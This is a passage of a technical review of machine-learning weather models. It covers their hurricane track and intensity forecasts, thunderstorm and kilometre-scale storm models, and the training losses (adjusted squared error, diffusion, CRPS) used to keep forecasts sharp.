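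*AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), from the Florida television station Local 10, reports that ECMWF's learned model also had lower track errors than NHC's official forecasts in 2025, but that its intensity forecasts had no skill.

The 2026 season has followed a similar pattern. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's model had five-day track errors as much as 30 per cent lower than those of NHC's official forecasts in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and an NHC method that combines several models and corrects their biases was more accurate than both.

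Hurricane Isaias struck Destin, in the Florida panhandle, as a Category 2 storm on 9 October 2026. The physics-based ensembles from ECMWF and the US weather service had predicted landfall too far west and at least a day late. More than three days ahead, Google DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, and its predicted location was the closest. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, adds that the learned ensembles from ECMWF and the US weather service ranked second on track, well ahead of the physics-based ones. The learned models also predicted a stronger storm at landfall than the physics-based models did.

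These comparisons are not fully independent. James Franklin, who compiled the 2026 season figures, and Wallace Hogsett, whose company analysed the Isaias forecasts, both co-authored Google DeepMind's paper on its model. But track errors are distances from observed positions, which leaves little room for judgement, and the lead has lasted for most of two seasons. However, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that a US physics-based ensemble had better track scores than the learned ensembles in *TCBench* (2026), a set of cyclone forecasting tests.

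### Where the accurate intensity comes from

Google DeepMind trained WeatherNext Cyclones, the model that ran in 2025, on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and almost 5,000 past storms from IBTrACS, an international database of best tracks. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of track, intensity and the extent of strong winds were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The three-day errors were around 100 km in position and 6 metres per second in intensity.

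The intensity does not come from the model's wind map. Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones*, a technical description of a converted copy of the released model, lists 16 cyclone outputs in addition to the usual winds, temperatures and pressures:

- whether a cyclone exists at a given place;
- its maximum wind speed and central pressure;
- the distance from the centre to the strongest wind;
- the distances to which winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots extend in each of four directions.

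The network learned these cyclone outputs, which are also maps, from the storm database, whereas it learned the ordinary wind field from weather analyses. After each six-hour step, the software uses the ordinary fields as part of the input to the next step and discards the cyclone outputs. A cyclone wind forecast of 70 metres per second therefore has no effect on the simulated atmosphere six hours later. The ordinary wind map may show a much weaker storm at the same time and place as the cyclone forecast.

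The model's grid is probably too coarse for it to work out intensity from a realistic core. Its cells are 28 km wide, and Google DeepMind reports that a smaller version with 111 km cells also performs very well. The whole core of most cyclones would fit inside one or two of those larger cells. The company says it does not yet fully understand how the models are so accurate at this resolution. A likely explanation is that larger features, such as the storm's breadth, the moisture around it and the change of wind with height, contain enough information to estimate the core's strength.

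Chalumeau and colleagues examined the wind maps of a closely related model, WeatherNext 2, which has the same architecture but comes from a separate training run. They compared its ensemble with the IFS ensemble for storms from 2025. WeatherNext 2 forecast position better for about 90 per cent of 41 storms, and it also located the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately. But for much of the forecast its strongest winds were weaker than those in ECMWF's operational analyses, even though its final training used those analyses. The IFS ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10 per cent.

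WeatherNext 2 kept a realistic statistical relation between wind and pressure. Chalumeau and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.83 between the storms' peak winds and lowest pressures, compared with −0.88 in the analyses, so deeper storms tended to have stronger winds. But the rank correlation would be the same if every wind were 20 per cent too weak, and a single peak value does not show how the wind varies with distance from the centre. The result is therefore compatible with the failures of gradient wind balance in FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and Aurora.

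The separate cyclone outputs are enough for a warning that gives a storm's expected path and maximum wind. Calculations of storm surge, waves or damage need a map of the wind, and the winds in a map taken directly from the ordinary fields would probably be too weak. A forecaster could instead use the maximum wind and the extent of strong winds from the cyclone outputs to construct an idealised storm. A scientist studying how a hurricane's core develops cannot substitute these outputs for the fields, because they describe the core without simulating it.

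The success with Melissa also doesn't show whether learned models can forecast unprecedented storms. IBTrACS covers all oceans and includes many Category 5 storms, so the model had examples of comparable strength. FourCastNet could forecast strong storms in an ocean where its training data contained none, provided the data included them elsewhere.

### Correcting the intensity afterwards

The same remedy works without a new weather model. In post-processing, researchers leave a learned model's forecast unchanged and train a second, much smaller model to estimate the storm's intensity from it. Gomez, Poulain--Auzeau and colleagues (2025) did this for Pangu-Weather and the spherical FourCastNet in *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models*. They took the forecast surface wind and pressure, 500 hPa height and 850 hPa temperature from a box 60 degrees wide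 around the storm's starting position, and trained the second model to predict the wind and central pressure recorded in IBTrACS.

The corrected forecasts were accurate up to five days ahead and gave reliable probabilities. Even a linear formula could extract useful information from the forecasts that was not in the starting state. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet therefore have some skill in predicting how a storm's strength will change, although their peak winds are too low. More elaborate image-processing networks had no clear advantage over simpler ones.

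ECMWF has applied the idea to AIFS, the model that forecast tracks well and intensity badly in 2025. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, trained a correction on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on those of 2025:

| | AIFS | AIFS with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias in maximum wind | −15 m/s | −1 m/s |
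| Average error during rapid intensification | 36 m/s | 12 m/s |

Rapid intensification is a rise in maximum wind of at least 15 metres per second in 24 hours. Over all storms, the corrected forecasts had an average error of about 6 metres per second, statistically indistinguishable from that of Google DeepMind's model. A separate correction can therefore match a system trained on weather and storm records together, at least for intensity. The correction changes only the reported wind and pressure, so the storm in the AIFS fields stays as smooth as before.

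The corrected forecasts still underestimate the peaks of some rapidly intensifying storms, as do all the systems that Maier-Gerber and colleagues compared. Removing the average bias cannot prevent this while part of the outcome remains unpredictable, as with record-breaking winds. Better information would reduce the shortfall. The correction does not yet use satellite images or measurements of heat stored in the ocean.

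## Thunderstorms: favourable conditions and the storms themselves

The updraught of a thunderstorm is usually a few kilometres wide, and an individual cell of heavy rain can grow or die within 15 minutes. The grid cells of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FourCastNet are roughly 25 km wide, and their long forecasts mostly advance in steps of six hours or more. A storm can therefore begin and end inside one grid cell between two time steps. These models can forecast at most whether the air over a region favours thunderstorms. Forecasting the storms themselves requires grid cells a few kilometres wide, and several groups have built learned models with such grids for single regions.

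### Instability and wind shear

Severe thunderstorms need air that rises readily and a wind that changes with height. Meteorologists measure the instability of the air by its convective available potential energy (CAPE), the energy that buoyancy gives to each kilogram of air as it rises through colder surroundings:

CAPE = ∫ g (T_parcel − T_air) / T_air dz,

where g is gravity, T_parcel is the temperature of the rising air, T_air is that of its surroundings, and the integral covers the heights at which the rising air is warmer. Air that stays 4 degrees warmer than its surroundings over a depth of 10 km gains about 1,600 joules per kilogram. If all of that became motion, the air would reach 56 metres per second, though mixing with drier air and the weight of the rain keep real updraughts well below this.

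Forecasters usually measure wind shear as the difference between the wind near the ground and the wind 6 km up. Shear tilts the storm so that rain falls beside the updraught instead of through it, which lets the storm last longer. For tornadoes, they also look at storm-relative helicity, which measures how much spin the wind in the lowest few kilometres can feed into the updraught.

Researchers calculate these quantities from a learned model's temperature, humidity and wind at each level, and CAPE is sensitive to small errors. In the example above, a 1-degree error in the temperature difference changes CAPE by a quarter. The humidity of a shallow layer near the ground largely determines how warm the rising air stays, and a thin warm layer just above it can prevent storms. Pangu-Weather has three levels in the lowest 1.5 km to represent these layers, and the 37-level GraphCast has seven.

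### Forecasts of storm conditions and heavy rain

In 2024 Feldmann and colleagues derived CAPE and shear from forecasts by Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FourCastNet for the 2020 season in the world's main severe-storm regions. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments* that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecast both quantities skilfully on several continents. This fits the models' strengths elsewhere, since warm, moist air masses and jet streams extend over many hundreds of kilometres.

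The highest values are harder to forecast. *Performance of the Pangu‐Weather Deep Learning Model in Forecasting Tornadic Environments* (Hua and colleagues, 2025) examined day-ahead forecasts for about 3,000 US tornadoes. At the grid point and hour closest to the storm report, Pangu-Weather generally forecast shear and helicity better than GFS, the US physics-based model. But across the surrounding grid points, in the hour or two before the storm, it tended to underpredict the peaks of CAPE, shear and helicity compared with GFS. A smooth forecast would produce both results. Recent versions of GFS also tend to underestimate CAPE in summer, according to *Improving Ensemble CAPE Forecasts with a Diffusion Model Incorporating Aerosol Information* (2026), so GFS is not a demanding standard for CAPE.

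Luo and colleagues looked more closely at ten strong tornadoes in central Oklahoma between 2013 and 2025. They ran Pangu-Weather, FuXi and two versions of FengWu from one to seven days ahead. They left out helicity in the lowest kilometre, which matters most for tornadoes, because they did not trust a value calculated from 13 levels. They calculated the ERA5 reference values by the same method as the forecasts, so their scores leave out most of the error from having so few levels.

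Pangu-Weather did best on helicity, but one of its other results shows how misleading an average error can be. The variable is the pressure at which rising air first forms cloud. High values mean a low cloud base, which favours tornadoes. Pangu-Weather had the smallest root-mean-square error a day ahead (38 hPa, compared with 50 to 57 for the others) and almost no average bias. Yet it was the worst of the four at picking out the quarter of the region with the lowest cloud bases. Its errors depended on the true value:

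| Cloud-base pressure in ERA5 | Average error, 1 day ahead | Average error, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 60 per cent of values | +9 hPa | +23 hPa |
| Next 30 per cent | −10 hPa | −14 hPa |
| Highest 10 per cent | −25 hPa | −37 hPa |

Some of this pattern would appear in any imperfect forecast, for the same reason as with record-breaking winds. Pangu-Weather's one-day maps had a correlation of 0.92 with ERA5's and 90 per cent of their spatial variation, so where ERA5 was 10 hPa above the regional average, the forecast should on average have been about 8.3 hPa above it. The imperfect correlation and the reduced variation each account for roughly half of that shortfall. The other models scored better partly because their pressures were about 15 hPa too high on average, which pushed more grid cells over the threshold. When Luo and colleagues added 16 hPa to all of Pangu-Weather's values,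 it scored higher than both versions of FengWu.

FuXi's main fault, unrelated to smoothing, was too much moisture in the air near the ground. The dew point there was 2.4 degrees too high, so FuXi forecast high CAPE over too large an area.

For the tornado of 19 May 2025, Luo and colleagues added GFS to the comparison. One day ahead, all the learned models missed a patch of low CAPE near the Red River, probably a cold pool (air chilled by evaporating rain that spreads out beneath a storm). GFS had a similar patch, slightly displaced. Seven days ahead, GFS showed no sign of tornado conditions, while the learned models still showed a broad, blurred area of them. This is only one storm, and the comparison slightly favours GFS because the team checked GFS against its own short forecast instead of ERA5.

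Forecasts of heavy rain show a similar loss of peaks. A study of rain over the United States (abstract in the US National Science Foundation's public archive) found that GraphCast had lower root-mean-square errors than GFS and the IFS but forecast too few intense events. Over Korea, *Event-Aware Loss Design for Forecasting of Convective Precipitation and Lightning* (2026) found that GraphCast and HRES both forecast light rain too often and falls of 20 mm or more in six hours too rarely. HRES does not average over outcomes, so its shortfall must have another cause. The paper attributes the shortfall to coarse grids and the approximate formulas for convection. GraphCast was trained on rain from ERA5, which also comes from such a formula.

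Training on better rain data reduces some errors in heavy rain, but not all of them. *Do Climate Models Need Microphysical and Convective Parameterizations to Generate Accurate Precipitation* (2026) describes a network that learned rain from satellite estimates. Around Indonesia and its neighbours, the network's heaviest daily falls were closer to the satellite estimates than ERA5's were in every month from 2022 to 2024. This is partly expected because the network was trained on the same satellite product. Its most extreme rain still covered too small an area.

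### Learned models on kilometre grids

A physics-based model with a grid of about 3 km or finer can simulate large thunderstorms directly, and weather services run such models over their own countries. A learned model can train on the storms in this output. Because the data cover only one region, the learned model also needs input describing the weather arriving from outside.

NVIDIA's StormCast, which Pathak, Cohen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Kilometer-Scale Convection Allowing Model Emulation using Generative Diffusion Modeling*, covers an area of the central United States about 1,500 by 1,900 km. It learned from three and a half years of output from HRRR, the US weather service's 3 km model. Each step takes an hour:

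M(t + 1 h) = F(M(t), S(t)) + r.

M is the storm-scale state (99 variables), and S is a coarse description of the large-scale weather (26 variables). S comes from ERA5 during training and from a GFS forecast when the model is run. The network F is trained to minimise squared error, so it blurs features smaller than 10 to 20 km, which are unpredictable an hour ahead. A second, generative network supplies the missing detail r. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in stages, guided by the present state and F's output, so different starting noise gives a different forecast.

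Adamov, Oskarsson and colleagues (2025), in *Building Machine Learning Limited Area Models*, instead used squared error alone. They built one model for the area around Switzerland, with a 2.2 km grid and one-hour steps, and another for the area around Denmark, with a 2.5 km grid and three-hour steps. Both receive a coarse global forecast for a border zone around the region, including its values for the next step, so that the inside and the border can develop together. Without this information, the Swiss model's forecasts went wrong within hours. A border 400 km wide worked as well as one of 1,600 km.

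The final Swiss model also receives the coarse forecast inside the region, which makes it partly a downscaling model. Downscaling adds local detail to a coarse forecast one moment at a time, without simulating how the detail develops. *Apeliotes* (2026) downscales with a generative network, which turns the output of a global learned model into kilometre-scale fields at many heights. This method takes less computation than a regional simulation, but pure downscaling cannot use a detailed starting state, such as the radar-based one that StormCast starts from.

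### How realistic the storms are

StormCast's storms have roughly the right amount of fine detail. In 14 forecasts for 2022, the energy of its radar echoes and low-level winds stayed within 20 per cent of HRRR's at all spatial scales. Those runs used ERA5 for the large-scale weather, so they had better large-scale information than a real forecast would.

The storms also had a plausible structure. In one Illinois case, air converged near the ground, warm and moist air rose above 2 km, and heavy rain fell, all at the same longitude. Four hours into another forecast, wind and temperature changed sharply along arcs surrounding the heaviest rain, as they do at the edge of a cold pool. Pathak and colleagues chose these cases by hand, and the hourly steps are too long to follow the growth of an individual updraught.

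In 135 forecasts from May and June 2024, five StormCast forecasts combined into one placed light rain about as well as a single HRRR forecast for the first few hours. StormCast's individual forecasts generally had larger errors than HRRR's, and the errors grew faster. Neither model had much skill for heavier rain.

The Swiss model of Adamov and colleagues had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. At weather stations, it had lower average errors than the Swiss weather service's physics-based forecasts for everything except temperature. It also put roughly the right amount of rain in roughly the right place. But the rain was too diffuse, and spectra showed that the wind and rain fields lacked fine detail. It forecast drizzle too often, and heavier rain and strong winds too rarely.

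The Swiss model's forecast of Storm Ciara in February 2020 began before the storm reached its region. Three days later, the forecast still had high winds in the Alpine valleys, though it weakened the strongest ones. The Danish model's forecast began with the storm already inside its region. Six hours later, it matched the strong winds at weather stations well but left out small fronts that had no clear connection to mountains or the coast. We would expect this from the double penalty. Mountains and coastlines do not move, so the wind patterns they cause are predictable and models trained on squared error still produce them, while a small front over open country may appear in many places.

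### Training data and training method

These models help separate the effects of the data from those of the training method. The clearest comparison is between StormCast's two networks, because both were trained on the same HRRR data.

| | Training data | Method | Storm-scale detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| StormCast, first network only | 3.5 years at 3 km | Squared error | Blurred, with weak updraughts |
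| StormCast, both networks | The same | Squared error, then generative | Close to HRRR |
| Swiss model of Adamov and colleagues | 4 years at 2.2 km | Squared error | Diffuse rain, too few strong winds |
| Varda-single | 19 years at 1 km, then 2 years of newer analyses | Squared error | Smooth convective rain, some wind peaks too weak |

*Varda-single-1.0* (Pennino, Zanetta and colleagues, 2026) describes Varda-single, a newer model from MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service. It covers the whole globe on a 31 km mesh that narrows to 1 km over the Alps, so it needs no border. It roughly matches the service's 1 km physics-based model for 33 hours and generally beats the 2 km version for five days. It still smooths convective rain, even though its grid is finer than the earlier Swiss model's and it has almost five times as many years of detailed data. More and finer data are therefore not enough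 while the model is trained to minimise squared error. A generative method is not enough by itself either, because a network trained only on ERA5 has no examples of thunderstorms to learn from.

The source of the data matters as well as its resolution. Pathak, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations*, trained a generative model called StormScope on US radar, satellite and lightning observations, without using a physics-based model. StormScope starts from the last hour of observations and forecasts in ten-minute steps. They compared it with the Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS), a 3 km physics-based ensemble, in 929 forecasts from March to August 2025. StormScope correctly forecast 75 per cent of strong radar echoes half an hour ahead and 50 per cent two hours ahead, compared with 47 and 34 per cent for WoFS, and it gave fewer false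 alarms. It was also better at forecasting new storms up to about 20 minutes before they appeared, probably because satellite images show the clouds growing before the rain starts. Three hours ahead, neither system had much skill at forecasting the most intense echoes.

WoFSCast, a learned model that imitates WoFS, performs about as well as WoFS. In a US test in spring 2026, forecasters clearly preferred StormScope to WoFSCast. This suggests that a network trained on a physics-based model's storms inherits that model's errors, though StormScope and WoFSCast differ in more than their data. StormScope also has an advantage in the scoring because it learned to predict radar echoes, while WoFS has to calculate them from simulated rain and hail. Pathak and colleagues corrected WoFS for its average bias to reduce this advantage. StormScope does not forecast temperature or wind, so nobody can check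 whether its storms have cold pools or balanced winds, and it gives no direct forecast of damaging gusts.

None of these results shows how the models handle a storm unlike those in their training data. StormCast's three and a half years of data contain 30,660 hourly states, but successive hours of one storm are nearly identical, and a type of storm that strikes the region once a decade may be missing. FourCastNet could forecast extreme Atlantic hurricanes after learning from Pacific typhoons, but a model trained on one region cannot learn from storms elsewhere. The StormCast team suggests training on a larger area and on longer simulations of past weather. The tests are also short, covering about five weeks for StormCast, a year for the Swiss and Danish models, and about 60 days of one US storm season for StormScope.

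## Training models to keep fine detail

StormCast keeps fine detail by adding a generative network to one trained on squared error. For global models, a Canadian team retrained GraphCast with a different loss, and Google DeepMind, ECMWF and NVIDIA trained networks to produce ensembles of distinct forecasts. Google's NeuralGCM, also global, solves physical equations for the large-scale flow. These global forecasts are much sharper than those of the original three models at the scales their grids can represent. Part of the added detail is noise, and it is less clear how closely the rest resembles real weather.

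### Why squared error removes detail

An ideal network trained on squared error would keep only the predictable part of each wave. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a derivation that also covers imperfect networks. Take all the waves of one wavenumber in a forecast map. Let a be their amplitude divided by the true amplitude, and let ρ be the correlation between the forecast waves and the true ones. It is 1 if every crest is in the right place and 0 if the positions are unrelated. The squared error at that wavenumber, as a fraction of the true energy, is

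error = a² + 1 − 2aρ = (a − 1)² + 2a(1 − ρ).

The term (a − 1)² is the error in amplitude. The other term is the penalty for putting waves in the wrong place, and it shrinks as a shrinks, because a weak wave does less harm when it is misplaced. Rearranging gives

error = (a − ρ)² + (1 − ρ²),

which is smallest when a = ρ. Energy is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the forecast with the smallest error has a fraction ρ² of the true energy. With a correlation of 0.5, the best amplitude is half the true one. The forecast then has 25 per cent of the true energy and an error of 0.75. A forecast with the same correlation at full strength has an error of 1, a third more.

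Here ρ is the correlation that the network achieves, which may be lower than the weather's predictability allows. A network that has not yet learned to predict waves of some length will therefore weaken them even if they are predictable. Subich and colleagues saw this during the training of a 1-degree version of GraphCast. At a wavelength of about 400 km, the amplitude of the temperature waves soon matched their correlation with the truth and stayed close to it. The network first flattened these waves, then partly restored them as it learned to predict their positions. When training moved on to forecasts of up to three days, the waves weakened again at the longer lead times.

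### A different loss for GraphCast

Subich and colleagues, who work for Canada's weather service, changed the loss so that weakening a wave no longer reduces the penalty for misplacing it. Their adjusted mean squared error is

AMSE = Σ { [√E_f(k) − √E_a(k)]² + 2 max[E_f(k), E_a(k)] × [1 − ρ(k)] },

where E_f and E_a are the energy of the forecast and of the analysis at wavenumber k, and the sum runs over all wavenumbers. Ordinary squared error has √(E_f E_a) in place of the maximum. As long as the forecast is weaker than the analysis, the maximum is simply E_a, and the network can lower its loss only by strengthening its waves or placing them better. For a correlation of 0.5, the two losses are:

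| Forecast amplitude | Squared error | Adjusted error |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true amplitude | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| The true amplitude | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The team started from a public version of GraphCast with 13 pressure levels and trained it further on ECMWF's operational analyses, starting with single six-hour steps and ending with three-day forecasts. This took about 26 GPU-days, compared with about a GPU-year to train a similar model from scratch.

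In forecasts for 2022, the effective resolution at long lead times improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, which Garg and colleagues call a larger gain than any change in network design has produced. The improvement is large, but the ratio of the two numbers exaggerates it because they are defined differently. The 1,250 km figure is the wavelength at which the original GraphCast had lost a quarter of its energy by day five. (Kasteleyn and colleagues used a looser threshold of one half, which partly explains why they found 870 km.) The retrained version is slightly too smooth at intermediate scales but recovers at finer ones, so for the 160 km figure Subich and colleagues instead used the wavelength below which it has too much energy.

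Training on longer forecasts makes GraphCast blurrier when the loss is squared error. With the adjusted loss, however, a version trained only on single steps had too much energy at wavelengths below about 450 km and was less accurate at every scale in longer forecasts. Training on three-day forecasts removed much of this small-scale noise.

The retrained model also forecast stronger storms. Between June and September 2022, its tropical cyclones were about as strong as those in the operational analyses, while the original model's were weaker, increasingly so at longer lead times. The two models had equivalent position errors. Five days ahead, both placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its actual position, but the original made it unrealistically weak. After retraining, the distribution of forecast wind speeds at North American weather stations also matched that of the analyses. However,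 the analyses underestimate both cyclone strength and station wind speeds. The windiest 2 per cent of winter station reports began at roughly 11.5 metres per second, compared with about 10 in the analyses.

A network could satisfy the new loss by adding a fixed pattern of noise that has nothing to do with the weather. To check for this, Subich and colleagues combined nine forecasts started 12 hours apart, all for the same moment, into an ensemble. Real detail should differ between such forecasts by about as much as the forecasts err. They scored the ensembles by CRPS, for which lower is better, and included versions of GraphCast retrained for the same time with squared and absolute error:

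| CRPS at day five | Geopotential, 500 hPa (m²/s²) | East–west wind, 850 hPa (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Original GraphCast | 84.3 | 1.340 |
| Retrained, squared error | 82.1 | 1.335 |
| Retrained, absolute error | 80.6 | 1.313 |
| Retrained, adjusted error | 80.5 | 1.341 |

The adjusted loss improved the score for geopotential, but more than half of that gain also appeared with squared error, so that part came from the extra training. The wind score did not improve, and training with absolute error gave the best score even though its forecasts were still too smooth. Rainfall scores became slightly worse at short lead times. Subich and colleagues explain that rain is local and never negative, so waves represent it poorly. The main argument for the new loss is therefore realistic intensity, with better probabilities a much weaker one.

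### Diffusion in GenCast

A single sharp forecast can show each storm in only one place, even when its location is uncertain. An ensemble can show that uncertainty without blurring by placing the storm differently in each member. GenCast (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) generates each member by diffusion, the method used in many image generators.

GenCast's network is also trained to minimise squared error, but its task is to remove noise. The developers take the true change in the weather over 12 hours, add random noise to it, and have the network estimate the original change. When the noise is heavy, the best estimate is a blurred average of many possible outcomes. To make a forecast, the computer starts from pure noise and moves only part of the way towards the network's estimate before running the network again. By chance, the partly cleaned map resembles some outcomes more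 than others, perhaps those with a storm slightly further north, so the next estimate averages over fewer outcomes and is sharper. After 20 rounds, only one outcome remains, and the computer adds this change to the current weather. It then draws new noise to forecast the next 12 hours.

In forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis in 2019, individual GenCast members had spectra close to ERA5's both one and 15 days ahead, while GraphCast and the GenCast ensemble mean were blurred. Price and colleagues also found that GraphCast's wind speeds were much too low on average, while GenCast's had almost no such bias. Averaging causes this bias. If the wind is certain to blow at 10 metres per second but is equally likely to come from the west or the east, the average wind is zero.

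### CRPS training in AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3

Diffusion is slow because it runs the network many times for each step. ECMWF took a quicker route for AIFS-ENS, which Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) describe in *AIFS-CRPS*. Their network makes several forecasts from the same starting state, each with different random noise fed into its inner layers, and the loss judges the forecasts as a group. For M forecasts x_j and an outcome y,

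CRPS = (1/M) Σ |x_j − y| − (1/2M²) Σ Σ |x_j − x_k|.

The first part of the score rewards forecasts close to the outcome, and the second rewards them for differing from each other. Suppose the wind at some place will be either 0 or 10 metres per second, with equal odds. If every member gives the blurred forecast of 5, the score is always 5. If half forecast 0 and half forecast 10, the first part is still 5, but subtracting the second part, 2.5, lowers the score to 2.5, which is better.

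Lang and colleagues could run only two members at full resolution during training. With so few, the formula above undervalues the spread. The usual correction divides the second part by 2M(M − 1) instead, but the corrected score is then perfect whenever one of the two members is exactly right, however wrong the other is. They therefore combined 95 per cent of the corrected score with 5 per cent of the original.

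Early versions of AIFS-ENS had the opposite fault to blurring. Contours of the 500 hPa surface turned wiggly in long forecasts as spurious energy appeared at small scales and spread to larger ones. Lang and colleagues traced the fault to the way the model steps forward, by adding a calculated change to the previous map. To move a front, the change has to cancel it exactly in its old position, and whatever it fails to cancel stays in the map for the next step. They now smooth the previous map before adding the change:

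x(t + 6 h) = S[x(t)] + f(x(t)),

where S reduces the map to a grid of about 300 km and back. The network f must then supply all the finer detail afresh at every step. Small-scale variability in the height field still rises slightly above that of the analysis, but its spectrum no longer changes much during the forecast.

CRPS has another weakness, which NVIDIA's team addressed in FourCastNet 3. The loss scores each grid point separately. Suppose that an ensemble is perfect, and that someone shuffles its members at random at every grid point. Each map becomes a meaningless patchwork, yet the score stays the same, because each point still has the same set of values. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *FourCastNet 3*, therefore added a second CRPS for the strength and position of every wave:

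loss = average of CRPS over grid points + λ × sum of CRPS over wave coefficients,

where λ sets the weight of the second part. A patchwork has far too much energy in short waves, so its loss is now high.

FourCastNet 3 also draws its noise as smooth patterns of several sizes that evolve over time, and it produces the next map directly instead of adding a change to the last one. Averaged over 2020, the energy in its forecasts 15 days ahead was within about 20 per cent of ERA5's at all wavenumbers, and one 30-day forecast showed no visible loss or build-up of energy. Bonev and colleagues credit both the loss function and the network's design, but do not report how much each contributed.

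The added term only partly removes the problem. It scores each wave separately, so shuffling waves between ensemble members would not change its value. The grid-point term would penalize some of this shuffling, but neither term compares one variable with another. A member could therefore combine plausible but incompatible wind and pressure maps without directly increasing the loss. In practice, the network calculates both maps together from the same noise, which makes it easy to keep them consistent, and in a forecast of Storm Dennis the strong winds did fit the pressure pattern.

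### The physics-based core of NeuralGCM

NeuralGCM has less to learn about how fronts sharpen, because its solver calculates how the wind carries air and stretches temperature contrasts. A neural network handles only processes smaller than the grid, separately in each vertical column. The developers also designed the loss to preserve fine detail. According to Subich and colleagues, the loss for the single-forecast version applies squared error only to smoothed maps, and another term matches the energy of the short waves regardless of their position. Nobody can tell from the published model whether the solver or the loss keeps the forecasts sharp.

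NeuralGCM's ensemble version is trained with CRPS on both grid points and waves, as FourCastNet 3 is, but its loss leaves out waves above wavenumber 80, which NeuralGCM filters to keep its solver stable. Chen and colleagues found that NeuralGCM has too little wind energy from about wavenumber 70 upward, so the filter and the cut-off are likely causes.

The solver also needs much more computing on a finer grid. It becomes unstable if air or waves cross much more than one cell in a time step, so halving the grid spacing doubles the number of steps. It also quadruples the number of columns, so the total computing rises about eightfold. The ensemble version of NeuralGCM has a 1.4-degree grid. A purely learned model does not have this limit on its time step and can take steps of 6 or 12 hours at any resolution.

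### The cost in accuracy and computing

A sharp forecast has a larger squared error than a smooth one with the same correlation. At full strength the error is 2(1 − ρ), compared with 1 − ρ² at the best amplitude, so the ratio between them is

2(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ²) = 2 / (1 + ρ).

Keeping waves at realistic strength instead of smoothing them increases the mean squared error by less than 3 per cent for large weather systems a few days ahead, where the correlation between forecast and outcome is 0.95, but doubles it for waves that are no longer predictable.

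Averaging an ensemble of sharp forecasts recovers the accuracy that a single one loses. If the mean of a perfect ensemble with unlimited members has a squared error of V, the mean of N members has a squared error of V(1 + 1/N), which is 2V for one member, 1.1V for ten and 1.02V for fifty. The main drawback of sharpness is then the extra computing needed to run more forecasts.

| | Accuracy | Training | One 15-day forecast |
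|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | Better CRPS than the IFS ensemble on 97% of 1,320 targets | About 160 TPU-days | 8 minutes |
| AIFS-ENS | 5 to 20% better than the IFS ensemble for most upper-air variables | About 900 GPU-days | 4 minutes |
| FourCastNet 3 | Better than the IFS ensemble, close to GenCast | About 3,700 GPU-days | 1 minute |

The times are only a rough guide because the processors differ (a TPU is Google's own chip for neural networks). GenCast runs its network 39 times for each 12-hour step, or 1,170 times for a 15-day forecast, while FourCastNet 3 runs its network 60 times. Training FourCastNet 3 took a lot of computation, partly because it used up to 16 ensemble members at once. Retraining GraphCast with the adjusted loss took far less computation than training any of these models and doesn't change the computation needed for each forecast, but it doesn't by itself produce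 an ensemble.

The ensemble scores do not show that keeping detail reduced accuracy. GenCast's ensemble mean had a root-mean-square error no higher than the IFS ensemble's on 96 per cent of targets. AIFS-ENS was worse than the IFS ensemble in some cases, mainly at 100 hPa and above, where its loss function gives errors little weight, and for rain after about day eight.

### Whether sharper forecasts are more physical

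None of these losses contains a term for conservation. A developer can impose conservation separately, for example by multiplying the dry-air pressure everywhere by the same factor after each step to return the total mass to its starting value. GraphCast's drift of 0.3 hPa over ten days would need a correction of less than 0.01 hPa at each six-hour step. A correction this small and uniform would not sharpen fronts or storms, so forecasts can be sharp or blurred whether or not the model conserves mass. Applying the correction during training might still affect the forecasts indirectly, since the network would adapt to it.

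Chen and colleagues used 50-member forecasts of the 500 hPa wind from a single starting date to test whether the energy at each scale changes realistically. In the IFS ensemble, energy at short wavelengths had fallen after 108 hours. NeuralGCM came closest to this pattern but lost too little energy at the smallest scales. The three purely learned models had realistic amounts of energy, but the amount at short wavelengths hardly changed in FourCastNet 3, apart from a small surplus near wavenumber 100, and grew in GenCast and AIFS-ENS. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a failure to transfer energy from small scales to large ones.

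Their method cannot distinguish such a transfer from energy gained or lost at one scale, and even the expected direction is uncertain. Li and colleagues calculated the flux in ERA5 for the upper troposphere in another summer case and found energy moving towards smaller scales at wavenumber 100, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues expect. Garg and colleagues note that the origin of the mesoscale spectrum is also disputed. A loss of energy at short wavelengths in the IFS may simply be the model removing noise from its starting conditions. Its members start from analyses with added disturbances, which Chen and colleagues say contain small-scale noise, whereas the learned models start without that noise.

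It is also unclear whether a good forecast should lose small-scale energy. Averaged over many starting dates, the real atmosphere has as much of it on day five as on day zero, apart from seasonal changes, and a realistic model should too. On a single date the energy can rise or fall with the weather, so the forecast should be compared with the ERA5 spectrum 108 hours later. Without that comparison, the near-constant energy in FourCastNet 3 may be realistic. Its year-long spectra, which stay close to ERA5's, also suggest this.

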